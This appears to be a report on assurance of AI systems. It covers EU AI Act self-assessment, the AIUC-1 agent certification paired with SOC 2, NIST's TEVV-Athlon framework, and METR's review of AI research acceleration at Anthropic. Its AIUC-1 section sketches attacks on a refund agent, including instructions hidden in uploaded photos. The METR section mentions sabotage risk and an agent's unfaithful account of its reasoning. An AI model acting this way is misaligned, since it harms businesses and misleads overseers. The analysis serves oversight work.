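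It is unclear how many notified bodies member states have designated under the Act. The Omnibus refers to delays in setting up the national arrangements for conformity assessment. As a stopgap, it allows notified bodies that already assess products such as medical devices to assess the AI in them too, if they have shown that they meet certain requirements, including independence and competence. These bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. A shortage of notified bodies could hold up providers of biometric systems, who need one for as long as the harmonised standards are incomplete, but it would not affect the Toronto vendor.

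### The argument over self-assessment

Critics object that internal control lets providers assess their own compliance. The Toronto vendor chooses the threshold for age bias, collects the CVs, runs the test, decides whether the result is good enough and signs the declaration. No outsider has to see the evidence before the tool starts rejecting applicants. The vendor can get a favourable result without lying by setting a looser threshold, and still comply with its own procedure.

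The European Parliament and Council limited third-party assessment "at least in an initial phase" on the grounds that professional certifiers knew product safety well but had little experience with the risks of systems such as hiring tools. Having inexperienced certifiers assess every CV tool might have produced expensive certificates of little value. The Commission can later extend the notified-body procedure to the other seven areas, after considering how well internal control works and whether notified bodies have the capacity.

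Defenders of self-assessment also point to enforcement after the sale. Market surveillance authorities, the national regulators who police products, can demand the technical documentation, the full training and test data and, if testing and other checks have not been enough, the source code. They can order the vendor to correct the tool or withdraw it from the market. If a vendor has built a hiring tool on its own general-purpose model, the Commission's AI Office takes over this role, and it can inspect premises and appoint outside auditors. A missing or incorrect declaration is itself a breach, and the authorities can compare the vendor's signed statement with the evidence. The vendor is therefore in a similar position to an advertiser who must have substantiation, except that the Act specifies much of what the vendor's file must contain.

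This reply depends on how likely a vendor is to be checked. Suppose the Toronto vendor has an annual turnover of €20 million, which makes its largest possible fine €600,000, and proper testing would cost €100,000. If the vendor cared only about the fine, it would save money by skipping the tests unless the chance of being caught and fined the maximum was above one in six. Smaller fines would raise that threshold. Losing access to the European market would be a much stronger deterrent, but authorities are likely to reserve it for serious cases.

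New York's experience suggests that authorities should not wait for complaints, because rejected applicants rarely know enough to make one. European authorities will be better placed, because applicants must be told that a high-risk system was involved and inspectors can draw a sample of providers from the register. An authority could pick 50 hiring tools at random, ask for the signed test reports and rerun some of the tests. If ten of the 50 failed, the Commission would have good evidence for bringing in notified bodies. If none failed, it could be 95% confident that fewer than about 6% of registered tools would fail the same check. This sample would miss vendors that had wrongly claimed an exemption, so the authority would need a second sample from the database entries of vendors claiming one.

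## Testing AI agents for certification: AIUC-1 and SOC 2

AIUC-1, a private standard for AI agents, requires third-party testing at least every three months. Agents act with some autonomy, for example by sending emails or paying refunds, so their mistakes can cost money before anyone notices. By comparison, the EU's AI Act lets most vendors check their own products, and ISO/IEC 42001 auditors do not have to test any model.

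The standard comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American start-up that launched publicly in July 2025. According to Fortune (2025), its founding team includes Rune Kvist, an early employee of Anthropic, and Rajiv Dattani, the former chief operating officer of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. AIUC writes the standard, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells insurance for certified agents.

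### Documents, safeguards and tests

AIUC supplied the July 2026 release of the standard with AIUC's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, its response to a consultation by the Financial Stability Board. The release has 51 requirements in force, in six areas:

| Area | Requirements | An example | Requirements for outside tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | Prevent one customer's data from reaching another | 0 |
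| Security | 10 | Detect attempts to manipulate the agent | 1 |
| Safety | 12 | Prevent harmful or out-of-scope answers | 3 |
| Reliability | 4 | Stop the agent from using its tools without authority | 2 |
| Accountability | 15 | Name a person who approves each kind of change | 0 |
| Society | 2 | Prevent misuse for cyberattacks or weapons | 0 |

Some requirements call mainly for documents, such as a plan for handling harmful outputs that names the people responsible. Others call for safeguards in the running system, such as a limit on what the agent can spend. The six requirements that call for outside tests cover resistance to attack, harmful answers, out-of-scope answers, risks specific to the customer, invented facts and tool use.

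Suppose an online furniture shop buys an agent that answers customers and can pay refunds of up to €100. An auditor would check the spending limit, the log of past refunds and the settings that restrict the agent to approved tools. A tester would then check whether a determined customer can get around the shop's intended limits and obtain money it does not owe, for example by falsely claiming that a delivery never arrived or by hiding an instruction in an uploaded photo.

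AIUC-1's society requirements are weaker than their titles suggest. The main evidence for preventing catastrophic misuse is test results from the developer of the underlying model, so a vendor can rely on tests that did not include the vendor's own prompts and tools. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser advises buyers to look closely at the society and safety testing, because documentation alone can satisfy some of the requirements.

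AIUC also treats several important safeguards as optional, including flagging high-risk outputs for human review and letting users stop the agent. Human approval before a sensitive action is a supplemental control that the vendor may choose. Not every agent needs all of these safeguards. An agent that needed a person to approve every €5 refund, for example, would save the shop little work. But a buyer could be wrong to assume that a certified agent always asks before doing something drastic.

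### Who tests and what a pass means

An outside auditor assesses the controls, while AIUC runs the technical tests, reviews the material and issues the certificate. Schellman, the first accredited auditor, describes the same division of work. BSI audits governance, policies and operational controls for the scheme, according to its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. Sensiba, an accounting firm that sells these audits, reports that auditors must review the agent's production code, configuration and logs. These are better evidence than the interviews and policies that can satisfy an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor.

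AIUC accredits its own auditors, a job usually left to a national body. Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, concludes that the scheme rests on AIUC's own authority. The vendor chooses which accredited auditor to hire, so auditors who want repeat business have the usual incentive to be lenient.

AIUC also helps vendors prepare for certification. The Cloud Security Alliance describes a process of about four to eight weeks in which AIUC's team looks for gaps in the vendor's controls and works with the vendor to fix them. AIUC then decides whether to grant the certificate. The rules for ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers forbid them from both helping a vendor in this way and certifying it. The help may well make the agent safer, but a different organization should then assess it.

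The published requirements and controls set no maximum failure rate. Testers must record their results, and the vendor must deal with the problems they find. A buyer who sees only the certificate cannot tell whether the agent resisted every attack or failed repeatedly before the vendor patched it.

The number of tests is less reassuring than it sounds. InsurTech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification* reports that certification involves more than 5,000 simulated attacks. If an agent resisted 5,000 randomly chosen attacks of one kind, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate would be 3/5,000, or 0.06%. If the tester divided the attacks equally among 50 kinds, each kind would get only 100 attempts, and the bound for each would be about 3%. These bounds apply only to attacks like the ones in the test, whereas a fraudster who finds one method that works will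 use it repeatedly.

### BlackLine's announcement

In November 2026, BlackLine, which sells accounting software, announced that it was the first "agentic financial operations platform" to earn AIUC-1 certification (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*). Being first distinguishes BlackLine from its competitors but does not show how often its agents make mistakes.

"Platform" is also broader than what AIUC certifies, which is an identified agentic system. *AIUC-1 Certification*, a page from Fin, whose customer service agent is certified, explains that a certificate covers a specific system or product scope and lasts 12 months. A company with several agents typically starts with the riskiest, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. That order is sensible, but it means a company can truthfully announce a certificate while most of its agents remain untested.

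A BlackLine customer should therefore check that the certificate names the agent it plans to use, and ask which model version, tools and data the tests covered. Zeltser warns that a vague scope such as "the agent" usually means the certificate will not cover what the customer uses. An announcement could avoid this vagueness by naming the agents, the release of AIUC-1 and the date of the latest tests. The release matters because AIUC revises the standard every quarter, so two certificates may be based on different criteria.

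Customers' own set-ups are also hard to test individually. ElevenLabs, which sells AI voices, reports that its technology powers more than three million voice agents. Customers use them for different jobs, such as sales and scheduling, and nobody could test each one with thousands of attacks. In its response to the Financial Stability Board, AIUC acknowledges that a provider's certificate does not show that a particular customer has configured an agent properly. It also argues that certification should not be treated as a synonym for assurance.

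### Pairing the certificate with SOC 2

In October 2026 the AICPA, the American accountants' body, and AIUC announced a joint offering for AI agents. It pairs an AIUC-1 certificate with a SOC 2 examination, in which a licensed accountant gives an opinion on a supplier's controls over data. The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) describes it as a combined form of assurance, but the two halves produce different statements:

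| | SOC 2 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Author of the criteria | AICPA | AIUC |
| Assessor | Licensed accountant | Accredited auditor for the controls, AIUC for the technical tests |
| Result | Accountant's opinion | AIUC's certificate |
| Time | A past date or period | 12 months, with new tests every quarter |
| Check on the assessor | Peer review of enrolled firms, and state licensing | AIUC accredits the auditors |

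The pairing makes technical sense. Suppose AIUC tests the furniture shop's agent on Monday and finds that nobody can talk it into an improper refund. If any vendor employee can rewrite the agent's instructions on Tuesday, the buyer can't rely much on that result. A SOC 2 accountant can check whether the vendor restricts who edits the instructions and records each edit. This check gives the buyer some reason to think that the agent in use is still the one AIUC tested, though it does not make the agent behave well.

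The buyer has to check that the SOC 2 report and the AIUC-1 assessment cover the same agent. A SOC 2 report on the vendor's cloud service from January to June may not cover an agent that the vendor launched in September. A single accounting firm may do both, since Sensiba (2026) announced full accreditation for AIUC-1 assessments in November. That would make the scopes easier to align, but the AICPA's peer review would not normally extend to AIUC's tests.

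*AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the AICPA and AIUC call their offering the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. "Comprehensive" is hard to reconcile with a standard that leaves human review of high-risk outputs optional. The assessors are independent of the vendor, provided that AIUC's help with preparation does not compromise that independence, but AIUC is less independent of its own standard, tests and insurance.

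The AICPA is also revising SOC 2. On 29 October it opened a consultation on the Trust Services Criteria, which are used to judge controls (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*). The public can comment until 15 January 2027 (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*). In November the AICPA proposed changes to a second set of criteria, which govern how a supplier describes its system (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*).

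Both sets of criteria apply to a supplier's whole information system, and an AI agent may be only one part of it. The description criteria could still be very useful to buyers of agents. If the final version required suppliers to state which model an agent uses, which tools it can access and who may change them, buyers could compare that description with the AIUC-1 certificate. Until the AICPA adopts new criteria, buyers have to ask suppliers for these details.

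### Why test results expire

A test result applies to a particular combination of model, instructions, tools and permissions. Changing any of them can make the result unreliable, even if the product keeps its name.

The furniture shop's agent might pass every test in March. In April its vendor switches to a newer model, which follows instructions better, including those that fraudsters hide in photos. In May the shop tells the agent to "do whatever it takes to keep customers happy". In June the agent gains access to customers' order histories, which a caller might get it to read out. In July the shop raises the refund limit from €100 to €1,000, so the same trick can cost the shop ten times as much.

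These changes do not invalidate every result. If the payment software enforces the refund limit, a new model cannot exceed it, however persuasive the fraudster. The tester would need to repeat the tests of whether the agent pays refunds it should not, but could leave the limit alone. AIUC recommends this kind of targeted retest whenever the vendor can show which parts a change does not affect. Its proposals to the Financial Stability Board would have a bank reassess an agent after changes to:

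- the model, its version, its supplier, its training or its safety settings;
- the instructions, filters or sources of information;
- the tools, connected systems or ability to run code;
- the agent's identity, permissions, spending authority or approval rules;
- its memory, its autonomy or its ability to delegate work to other agents;
- monitoring, logging or human oversight;
- the hosting or an important supplier;
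- the customers, countries, scale or purpose of its use;
- known threats, after an incident or near miss, or when performance falls.

Some of these events happen without any decision by the vendor. For example, a new kind of attack can make an old test result obsolete even though the agent has not changed.

AIUC's standard is less demanding than this list. It requires the vendor to define which changes need approval, name a person to approve each kind and test those changes internally before release. Outside tests are scheduled quarterly and are not triggered by changes, so a vendor could replace the model the day after one test and wait almost three months for the next. If the vendor makes one change a week, and each has a 2% chance of breaking a safeguard, the chance of at least one break in the 13 weeks between tests is 1 − 0.98¹³, or about 23%. With yearly tests it would be about 65%.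 Quarterly tests are an improvement over yearly ones, but they cannot replace a retest after an important change.

The standard gives a 10% shift in test performance as an example of such a change. That threshold could miss a serious decline. An agent whose resistance to attacks falls from 99% to 90% has lost only nine percentage points, but it fails ten times as often. For rare failures, the vendor should base the threshold on the relative change in the failure rate instead.

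Logs help an assessor find out whether a result still applies. AIUC recommends recording what the agent received, which tools it used and with what permissions, who approved its actions, and what happened. It warns against relying on the agent's own account of its reasoning, which may not match how it reached a decision. For a disputed refund, the payment record and the customer's messages are better evidence than the agent's explanation that it followed the policy.

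### Does insurance make the tester honest?

Most assessors lose little when a product they approved goes wrong, but an insurer has to pay. AIUC's founders argue that this gives them a reason to test strictly, because AIUC would lose money directly if the agents it certified failed. ElevenLabs was the first company to take out a policy backed by AIUC-1. Its announcement does not show how strict the tests were, but an insurer that expected frequent failures would have had a reason to charge more or refuse coverage.

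The argument is strongest when the tester bears the losses. Mindgard, which sells AI security tests, reports in *AIUC-1 Explained* that AIUC earns a commission on policies from a partner insurer, plus another that depends on how the policies perform. InsurTech Insights also says leading insurers provide the cover. On these accounts, a company other than AIUC pays most of the claims.

Suppose a vendor's unreliable agent causes $80,000 of claims in an average year, but the annual premium is only $50,000. An insurer that tested the agent itself and carried the whole risk would lose $30,000 a year, before expenses, by approving it. Now suppose a separate tester earns 15% of the premium and 10% of the insurer's profit on all its policies. Approving the agent earns the tester $7,500 in commission. After paying that commission, the insurer loses $37,500 on the policy, which reduces the tester's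 share of the profit by $3,750, so the tester still gains $3,750. With these figures, the tester would lose money by approving the agent only if its share of the profit exceeded 20%.

AIUC's actual terms may be stricter, and a run of bad claims could lead the partner insurer to end the partnership. The partner also has good reason to check AIUC's work. But the size of the incentive depends on the contract between the two companies, which a buyer of the agent does not normally see.

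Critics, including Zeltser, compare the scheme with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them, which contributed to inflated ratings. Zeltser also cites Zack Korman's argument that AIUC's combination of roles creates conflicts at every step. If AIUC fails too many vendors, it issues fewer certificates and insures fewer agents. But rating agencies did not insure the bonds they rated, so AIUC has an incentive to certify carefully that they lacked. That incentive disappears when a certified vendor doesn't buy a policy.

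Insurance also covers only some harms. An insurer cares about failures that lead to claims, such as a large unauthorised payment. If an agent gives thousands of customers slightly worse answers because of their accents, most of them will never know, and the insurer will pay nothing. Like Pieces Technologies' contractual guarantee, a policy is no evidence of how often the product fails. The premium would be more informative. If an insurer charges $10,000 a year for $1 million of cover and wants to make a profit, it must expect to pay out less than $10,000 a year on average.

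AIUC discloses its commercial interest and has warned the Financial Stability Board that relying on a few assurance providers or test methods could create false confidence across many institutions at once. That risk applies to AIUC-1, because AIUC does the technical testing itself. AIUC could reduce the risk by letting other firms run the tests and by publishing both the number of agents that initially fail and the claims paid on certified agents. An insurer with no stake in AIUC could then use that evidence to decide whether to accept its certificates.

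### A public method from NIST

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has drafted a method for designing such tests. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) announced the draft in August and invited comments until 6 October. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. The method has four stages, covers many kinds of AI, from statistical models to agents, and is not tied to a certificate or an insurance policy.

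An organisation builds its own assessment, called a TEVV-Athlon, around what it wants to find out. It tests the system through "Events" and "Tools", which produce data on "Blocks" related to the concepts it wants to measure. For the refund agent, one Event might be a day on which testers pose as dishonest customers, and another might be a month of supervised use with real ones. A Tool might be a program that generates thousands of fraudulent requests. The results could provide data on improper refunds and on genuine customers whom the agent wrongly refused. Both measures are needed because an agent that refused every request would do well on the first alone.

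ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) contrasts NIST's approach with one-size-fits-all tests. NIST's approach suits agents because a refund agent and a coding agent can fail in very different ways. In *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, Marks (2026) thinks it should be useful to managers who rely on checklists.

Because NIST's method lets vendors choose their own Events, two vendors could both follow it and produce results that nobody can compare. A vendor could also choose easy Events. AIUC-1, by contrast, requires every certified vendor to have the same six kinds of test, run by someone other than the vendor. NIST's method offers a public vocabulary for describing a test, and NIST doesn't sell insurance. NIST also asked for comments from people who use evaluation reports, including purchasing staff.

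AIUC could publish its tests in NIST's terms, with the number of attempts and the failure rate for each. It could keep the exact attacks secret so that vendors could not train their agents to pass. The furniture shop could then hire another firm to run a similar test on the shop's agent, using the shop's refund limit, and compare the results.

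## Outside review of a frontier developer: METR and Anthropic

AIUC tests agents that vendors sell. Frontier developers, which build the most capable AI models, also have unreleased models, and outsiders learn little about these by testing only public products. In 2026 the non-profit evaluator METR spent eleven weeks examining internal data at Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR concluded that the speed-up was larger than Anthropic had told the public in August, but Anthropic withheld most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

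### Four levels of assurance

In January, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for reviews of this kind. The levels indicate how much an assessor saw and how much the assessor took on trust.

| Level | What the assessor can see | Reliance on the company's statements | Duration | What the assessor can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
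| AAL-1, limited | Several versions of a model through a programming interface, with some safeguards switched off, and a few internal documents | Heavy | A few weeks to a few months | One system has no glaring problems |
| AAL-2, moderate | Some of a model's inner workings, samples of training logs, records of computing use and decisions, and staff in several departments | Moderate, because direct evidence is the main basis for the conclusion | Months at least | The company did what it said in the areas examined |
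| AAL-3, high | All models, training data and safety-related messages, with authority to examine anything | Low, though the assessor assumes that the monitoring works | Several years | The company's claims are very likely true, and most concealment would come to light |
| AAL-4, very high | All of that, plus tamper-evident logs and surprise inspections of buildings | Almost none | Continuous | The claims hold even if the company is trying to deceive |

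Brundage and colleagues consider AAL-1 the peak of current practice. They recommend it as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They thought AAL-2 could be ready by mid-2026, given some investment. They think AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible, because an assessor at those levels needs to know that the company has left nothing out. An employee can disable a safety feature with a small change, or carry a model out of a data centre on a USB stick. They think AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year if research gets enough money.

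By a very rough estimate, an AAL-1 review costs $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 review $1 million or more. The two highest levels could cost several million dollars a year.

They call AAL-1 "limited assurance", a term accountants also use, but admit that some professions would not count such a review as an audit at all. Their sample conclusion for AAL-1 is worded in the negative, as accountants' conclusions are at this level. After three weeks with a model, the assessor reports finding no evidence that it can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. A more skilled attacker might still get that help from it.

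At every level, Brundage and colleagues want assessors to consider the whole company, because a correct finding about one product can mislead people about the rest. One version of this mistake, which they call "portfolio blindness", is to check the most visible or best-behaved model and miss a riskier one that only staff can use. Unlike an ISO/IEC 42001 audit, a frontier audit is supposed to test the models as well as examine the organisation.

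Many of the people who designed the scale work for organisations that carry out assessments, including three at METR and two at AIUC. They list METR's first review of an Anthropic risk report among the earliest AAL-1 audits. That classification may well be right, but METR's staff helped write the scale it is based on.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR had been reviewing Anthropic's safety reports for a year. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined the company's argument that two of its models posed a very low risk of acting on their own in ways that could lead to a catastrophe. Anthropic gave METR both redacted and unredacted drafts. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, and again had access to an unredacted copy. METR has also examined internal safeguards at Anthropic and OpenAI, according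 to its *Updates*.

In those reviews, METR mainly judged arguments that Anthropic had written. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, examines the company itself. If AI speeds up AI research, the resulting models may speed it up further, and dangerous abilities could arrive before anyone has prepared for them.

*METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that METR worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, and interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees. The staff time comes to a little over half a year's work for one person. Anthropic gave METR internal data on the main stages of training, the computing power used in each area and the benchmark scores of unreleased models. It also shared its own analyses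 of how much AI speeds up its work and its forecasts for a future model, according to METR's list, quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds staffing data and employee surveys, but notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models.

### The estimate

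METR's main public measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how quickly Anthropic's scores rose before and after October 2025. If they had risen by 10 points a year before that date and by 19 points a year since, for example, the ratio would be 1.9. The results, as Bot Mutiny reports them, vary with the method:

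| Basis | Speed of progress compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index | 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| The same index under other reasonable methods | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About twice, though 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise it |

METR offers two explanations for the drop to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, making the later rise look steeper than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case the lower figure is misleading. A reader cannot tell which explanation is right, and this matters because 1.4 would be a much less dramatic finding.

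The estimate applies only to well-specified tasks, where a computer or a marker can easily check the answer. Research also involves choosing good questions and noticing odd results, and progress there may be slower. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year ago. This omits both the limit to well-specified tasks and the wide range of uncertainty, and shows that an assessor's findings can be oversimplified as easily as a vendor's test results.

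METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. According to Lorica, METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the speed-up, but thinks that factors other than AI probably played a larger part in late 2025. If progress is now twice as fast as before, then by METR's estimate AI alone would have made it about 1.8 times as fast.

Adding internal scores from unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7, in one of Anthropic's own documents, to about 1.9. Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, points out that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with the model Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. The unreleased models' scores make that argument hard to sustain. An assessor without those scores would have been exposed to portfolio blindness.

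METR seems to have been surprised by its result. Mowshowitz reports that its team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, one of its researchers, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. This makes bias towards a dramatic result less likely, though it does not make the measurement more precise. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) attributes the conclusion to "most" of the METR staff who worked on the assessment, so some of them may have disagreed.

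### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In August, Anthropic had published a risk report that discussed the same question. According to Brinsa, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version, which was less definite. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

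METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than the public wording, "less than two". The public wording was arguably true, but 1.97 is only 1.5% below 2, and the confidence interval for METR's later estimate runs from 1.5 to 2.8. Neither side had a method that could reliably distinguish 1.97 from 2, and readers of the public version could not know how close to 2 the figure was.

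The wording mattered because Anthropic had made a factor of two a threshold in its safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes two conditions for meeting the threshold in the July 2026 version. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress in capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The speedup must also plausibly be due to AI automating the work rather than to more computing power or other inputs.

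In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day as the assessment, METR agrees that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thinks it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An accountant might call this a qualified conclusion because METR accepts the report's main claim with one important exception.

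Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, without having worked on the assessment or seen the redacted parts. Cotra concludes from the public report and the policy that the threshold has already been crossed. Whether it has depends on how strictly one reads the policy. If the policy requires that overall progress has doubled and that AI is plausibly the main cause, Anthropic has met both conditions. If only the part of the speed-up due to AI counts, METR's figures give about 1.8, which is short of the required doubling. The result is uncertain on either reading because the confidence interval extends well above and below two.

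In early November, Anthropic said in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, as Cotra reports. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The policy allows this because expecting a doubling is enough. Anthropic therefore did not concede that its July models had crossed the threshold or that its August wording was misleading.

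### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's report, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material, and whether any finding depended heavily on that material. METR also published a table of important evidence that it could and could not discuss. It found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

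Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from continuing over the next year. This may be the most important statement in the assessment for anyone making plans. But according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so readers have very little to check METR's conclusion against.

Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the redacted case for acceleration is stronger than the published one. That may be true, but METR also writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine them. Readers therefore cannot assume that the missing evidence all points the same way, and another qualified assessor might have interpreted it differently.

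Anthropic's motives are also hard to judge from outside. A company about to sell shares may want investors to hear that it is improving its models twice as fast as before, but if it has promised to be careful, it may not want the public to hear that it has crossed one of its own warning lines. The redactions could have served either interest or, as Anthropic said, kept useful methods from competitors.

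An assessment can be useful even if its evidence is private. Buyers never see the working papers behind a SOC 2 report, but they can follow the reasoning from the tests and results the report lists. The public part of METR's assessment presents the benchmark analysis in some detail, but for much of the rest it only lists the gaps.

### Who paid, who chose the scope and who could stop publication

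Anthropic did not pay for the assessment, but it gave METR free tokens (the units in which developers charge for the use of their models), most of which METR used to analyse data. METR says that it is funded by donations, has never accepted funding from AI companies and cannot take donations from employees of frontier developers. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. A small part of its income comes from a contract with the European Commission's AI Office.

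This removes the most obvious conflict of interest in SOC 2 reports and ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, where the company being checked pays the assessor. METR still depends on Anthropic for access. Brundage and colleagues note that a developer can usually decide whether to let evaluators in, so an evaluator that publishes an unwelcome finding may not be let in again. METR's criticism of the August report suggests that this risk did not keep it quiet.

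It is less clear who sets the scope. When METR reviews a risk report, Anthropic has already decided which claims to make. In the November assessment, METR looked at the company's research as a whole, but Anthropic decided what data to offer. It is unclear who framed the question, or whether METR could have demanded records that Anthropic preferred to withhold. At AAL-3, the assessor would be able to demand such records.

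METR says it could share its highest-level conclusions freely, so Anthropic does not seem to have been able to veto them. Anthropic's right to redact was still very broad, because nearly everything METR learned inside the company was non-public. Brundage and colleagues want an arbitrator, or eventually a standards body, to settle disputes over redactions. A developer that refuses access without good reason should also expect an unfavourable conclusion from the assessor, as it would from a financial auditor.

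### Which level the assessment reached

METR calls the assessment "high-access". That describes what Anthropic let it see, and readers should not confuse it with "high assurance", the name of AAL-3. Comparing the assessment with the criteria one at a time gives a mixed result:

| Criterion | What METR had | Closest level |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Eleven weeks | AAL-1 or AAL-2 |
| Internal records | Data on computing power, staffing, surveys and forecasts, and the private risk report | AAL-2 |
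| Interviews | About 15 employees | AAL-2 if they came from several departments, otherwise AAL-1 |
| Breadth | The company's whole research effort, but one source of risk | Between AAL-1 and AAL-2 |
| Access to models | Benchmark scores for unreleased models, without unrestricted use of them | Unclear |
| Repeating the company's tests | New analyses of Anthropic's scores | AAL-2 only if METR also reran some of the tests |
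| Reliance on the company | METR did its own analysis of data that Anthropic supplied | Between AAL-1 and AAL-2 |

METR's review is best described as AAL-1, with AAL-2 access to records. It is weakest on the benchmark scores. METR could analyse them in different ways, which is how it found the range of 1.1 to 2.9. But reanalysing the scores might not reveal it if Anthropic had tested its older models less thoroughly than its newer ones. An AAL-2 assessor would rerun a sample of the tests, and it is unclear whether METR did so.

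A stricter reader could rate the review lower. The access requirements are cumulative, so a review must meet those of AAL-1 before it can count as AAL-2, and AAL-1 includes direct use of several versions of a model. METR evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September, while this assessment was under way, so the rating could depend on whether that separate evaluation counts.

Nothing suggests that the assessment came close to AAL-3. METR observed the company for eleven weeks and had limited access. If Anthropic had kept a whole project out of the data, METR would probably not have known. METR acknowledged that the methods in its 2025 pilot would likewise not hold up against a developer that tried to game the review. There is no sign that Anthropic tried to, and it gave METR figures that undermined its own public statement.

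The assessment is hard to place partly because of the scale itself. Brundage and colleagues describe their levels as preliminary sketches, and they had in mind reviews of safety and security claims, such as whether a safeguard works. Estimating research speed is a different sort of task. Two careful people could place this assessment at different levels, which would make the AALs poor criteria by the accountants' standard of consistency. It would help if METR stated the level it was aiming for, as Brundage and colleagues recommend for every audit report.

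### A developer's own report as evidence

Most people who want to know whether a frontier model is safe have only what the developer publishes, mainly system cards and risk reports. A system card accompanies a new model and describes the tests it went through and how it behaved. A risk report argues that the danger from one or more of the developer's models is acceptable.

These documents contain information that nobody else could provide, such as results from tests on unreleased versions. But they belong near the bottom of the ranking of evidence given at the start, with the responsible party's other documents. Brundage and colleagues find that system cards vary widely, often leave out the methods, and sometimes mention outside testers without naming them. An outsider generally cannot check the exact conditions of a test, whether the result would hold in ordinary use, or whether the company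 left out or softened an unfavourable finding.

Even a company that is trying to be open can give inadequate evidence for its claims. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. In May, METR (2026) agreed with that conclusion but found the evidence for it inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of staff about how they used the model. METR objected that the sample was too small, the answers too coarse and the framing poor, and that its own earlier research had shown how badly people judge such things. Anthropic's argument also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it, a possibility METR studied in August.

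METR also found that Anthropic's summary had wrongly counted one person's missing answer as a "no". Such an error can matter in a small survey. Suppose a company asks 20 researchers, chosen at random from its staff, whether a model could replace a junior colleague, and reports that all 20 said no. The 95% upper bound on the share of all its researchers who would say yes is then about 14%. If one of the 20 had left the question blank and would have said yes, the bound rises to about 22%. Nobody could have found Anthropic's error from the published summary without seeing the individual answers.

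METR accepted the conclusion anyway because other evidence had appeared by May, including METR's own tests of the model and the absence of any public report of the model automating a major field. On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed. A report can therefore reach a true conclusion with a poor argument, and a reader who trusted this one would have been right mostly by luck.

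Anthropic planned to revise the report in response. METR published its original review alongside an updated one and told readers to rely on the original, which kept the mistake on record. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic's report drew substantially on unpublished evidence, including internal tests and the company's monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

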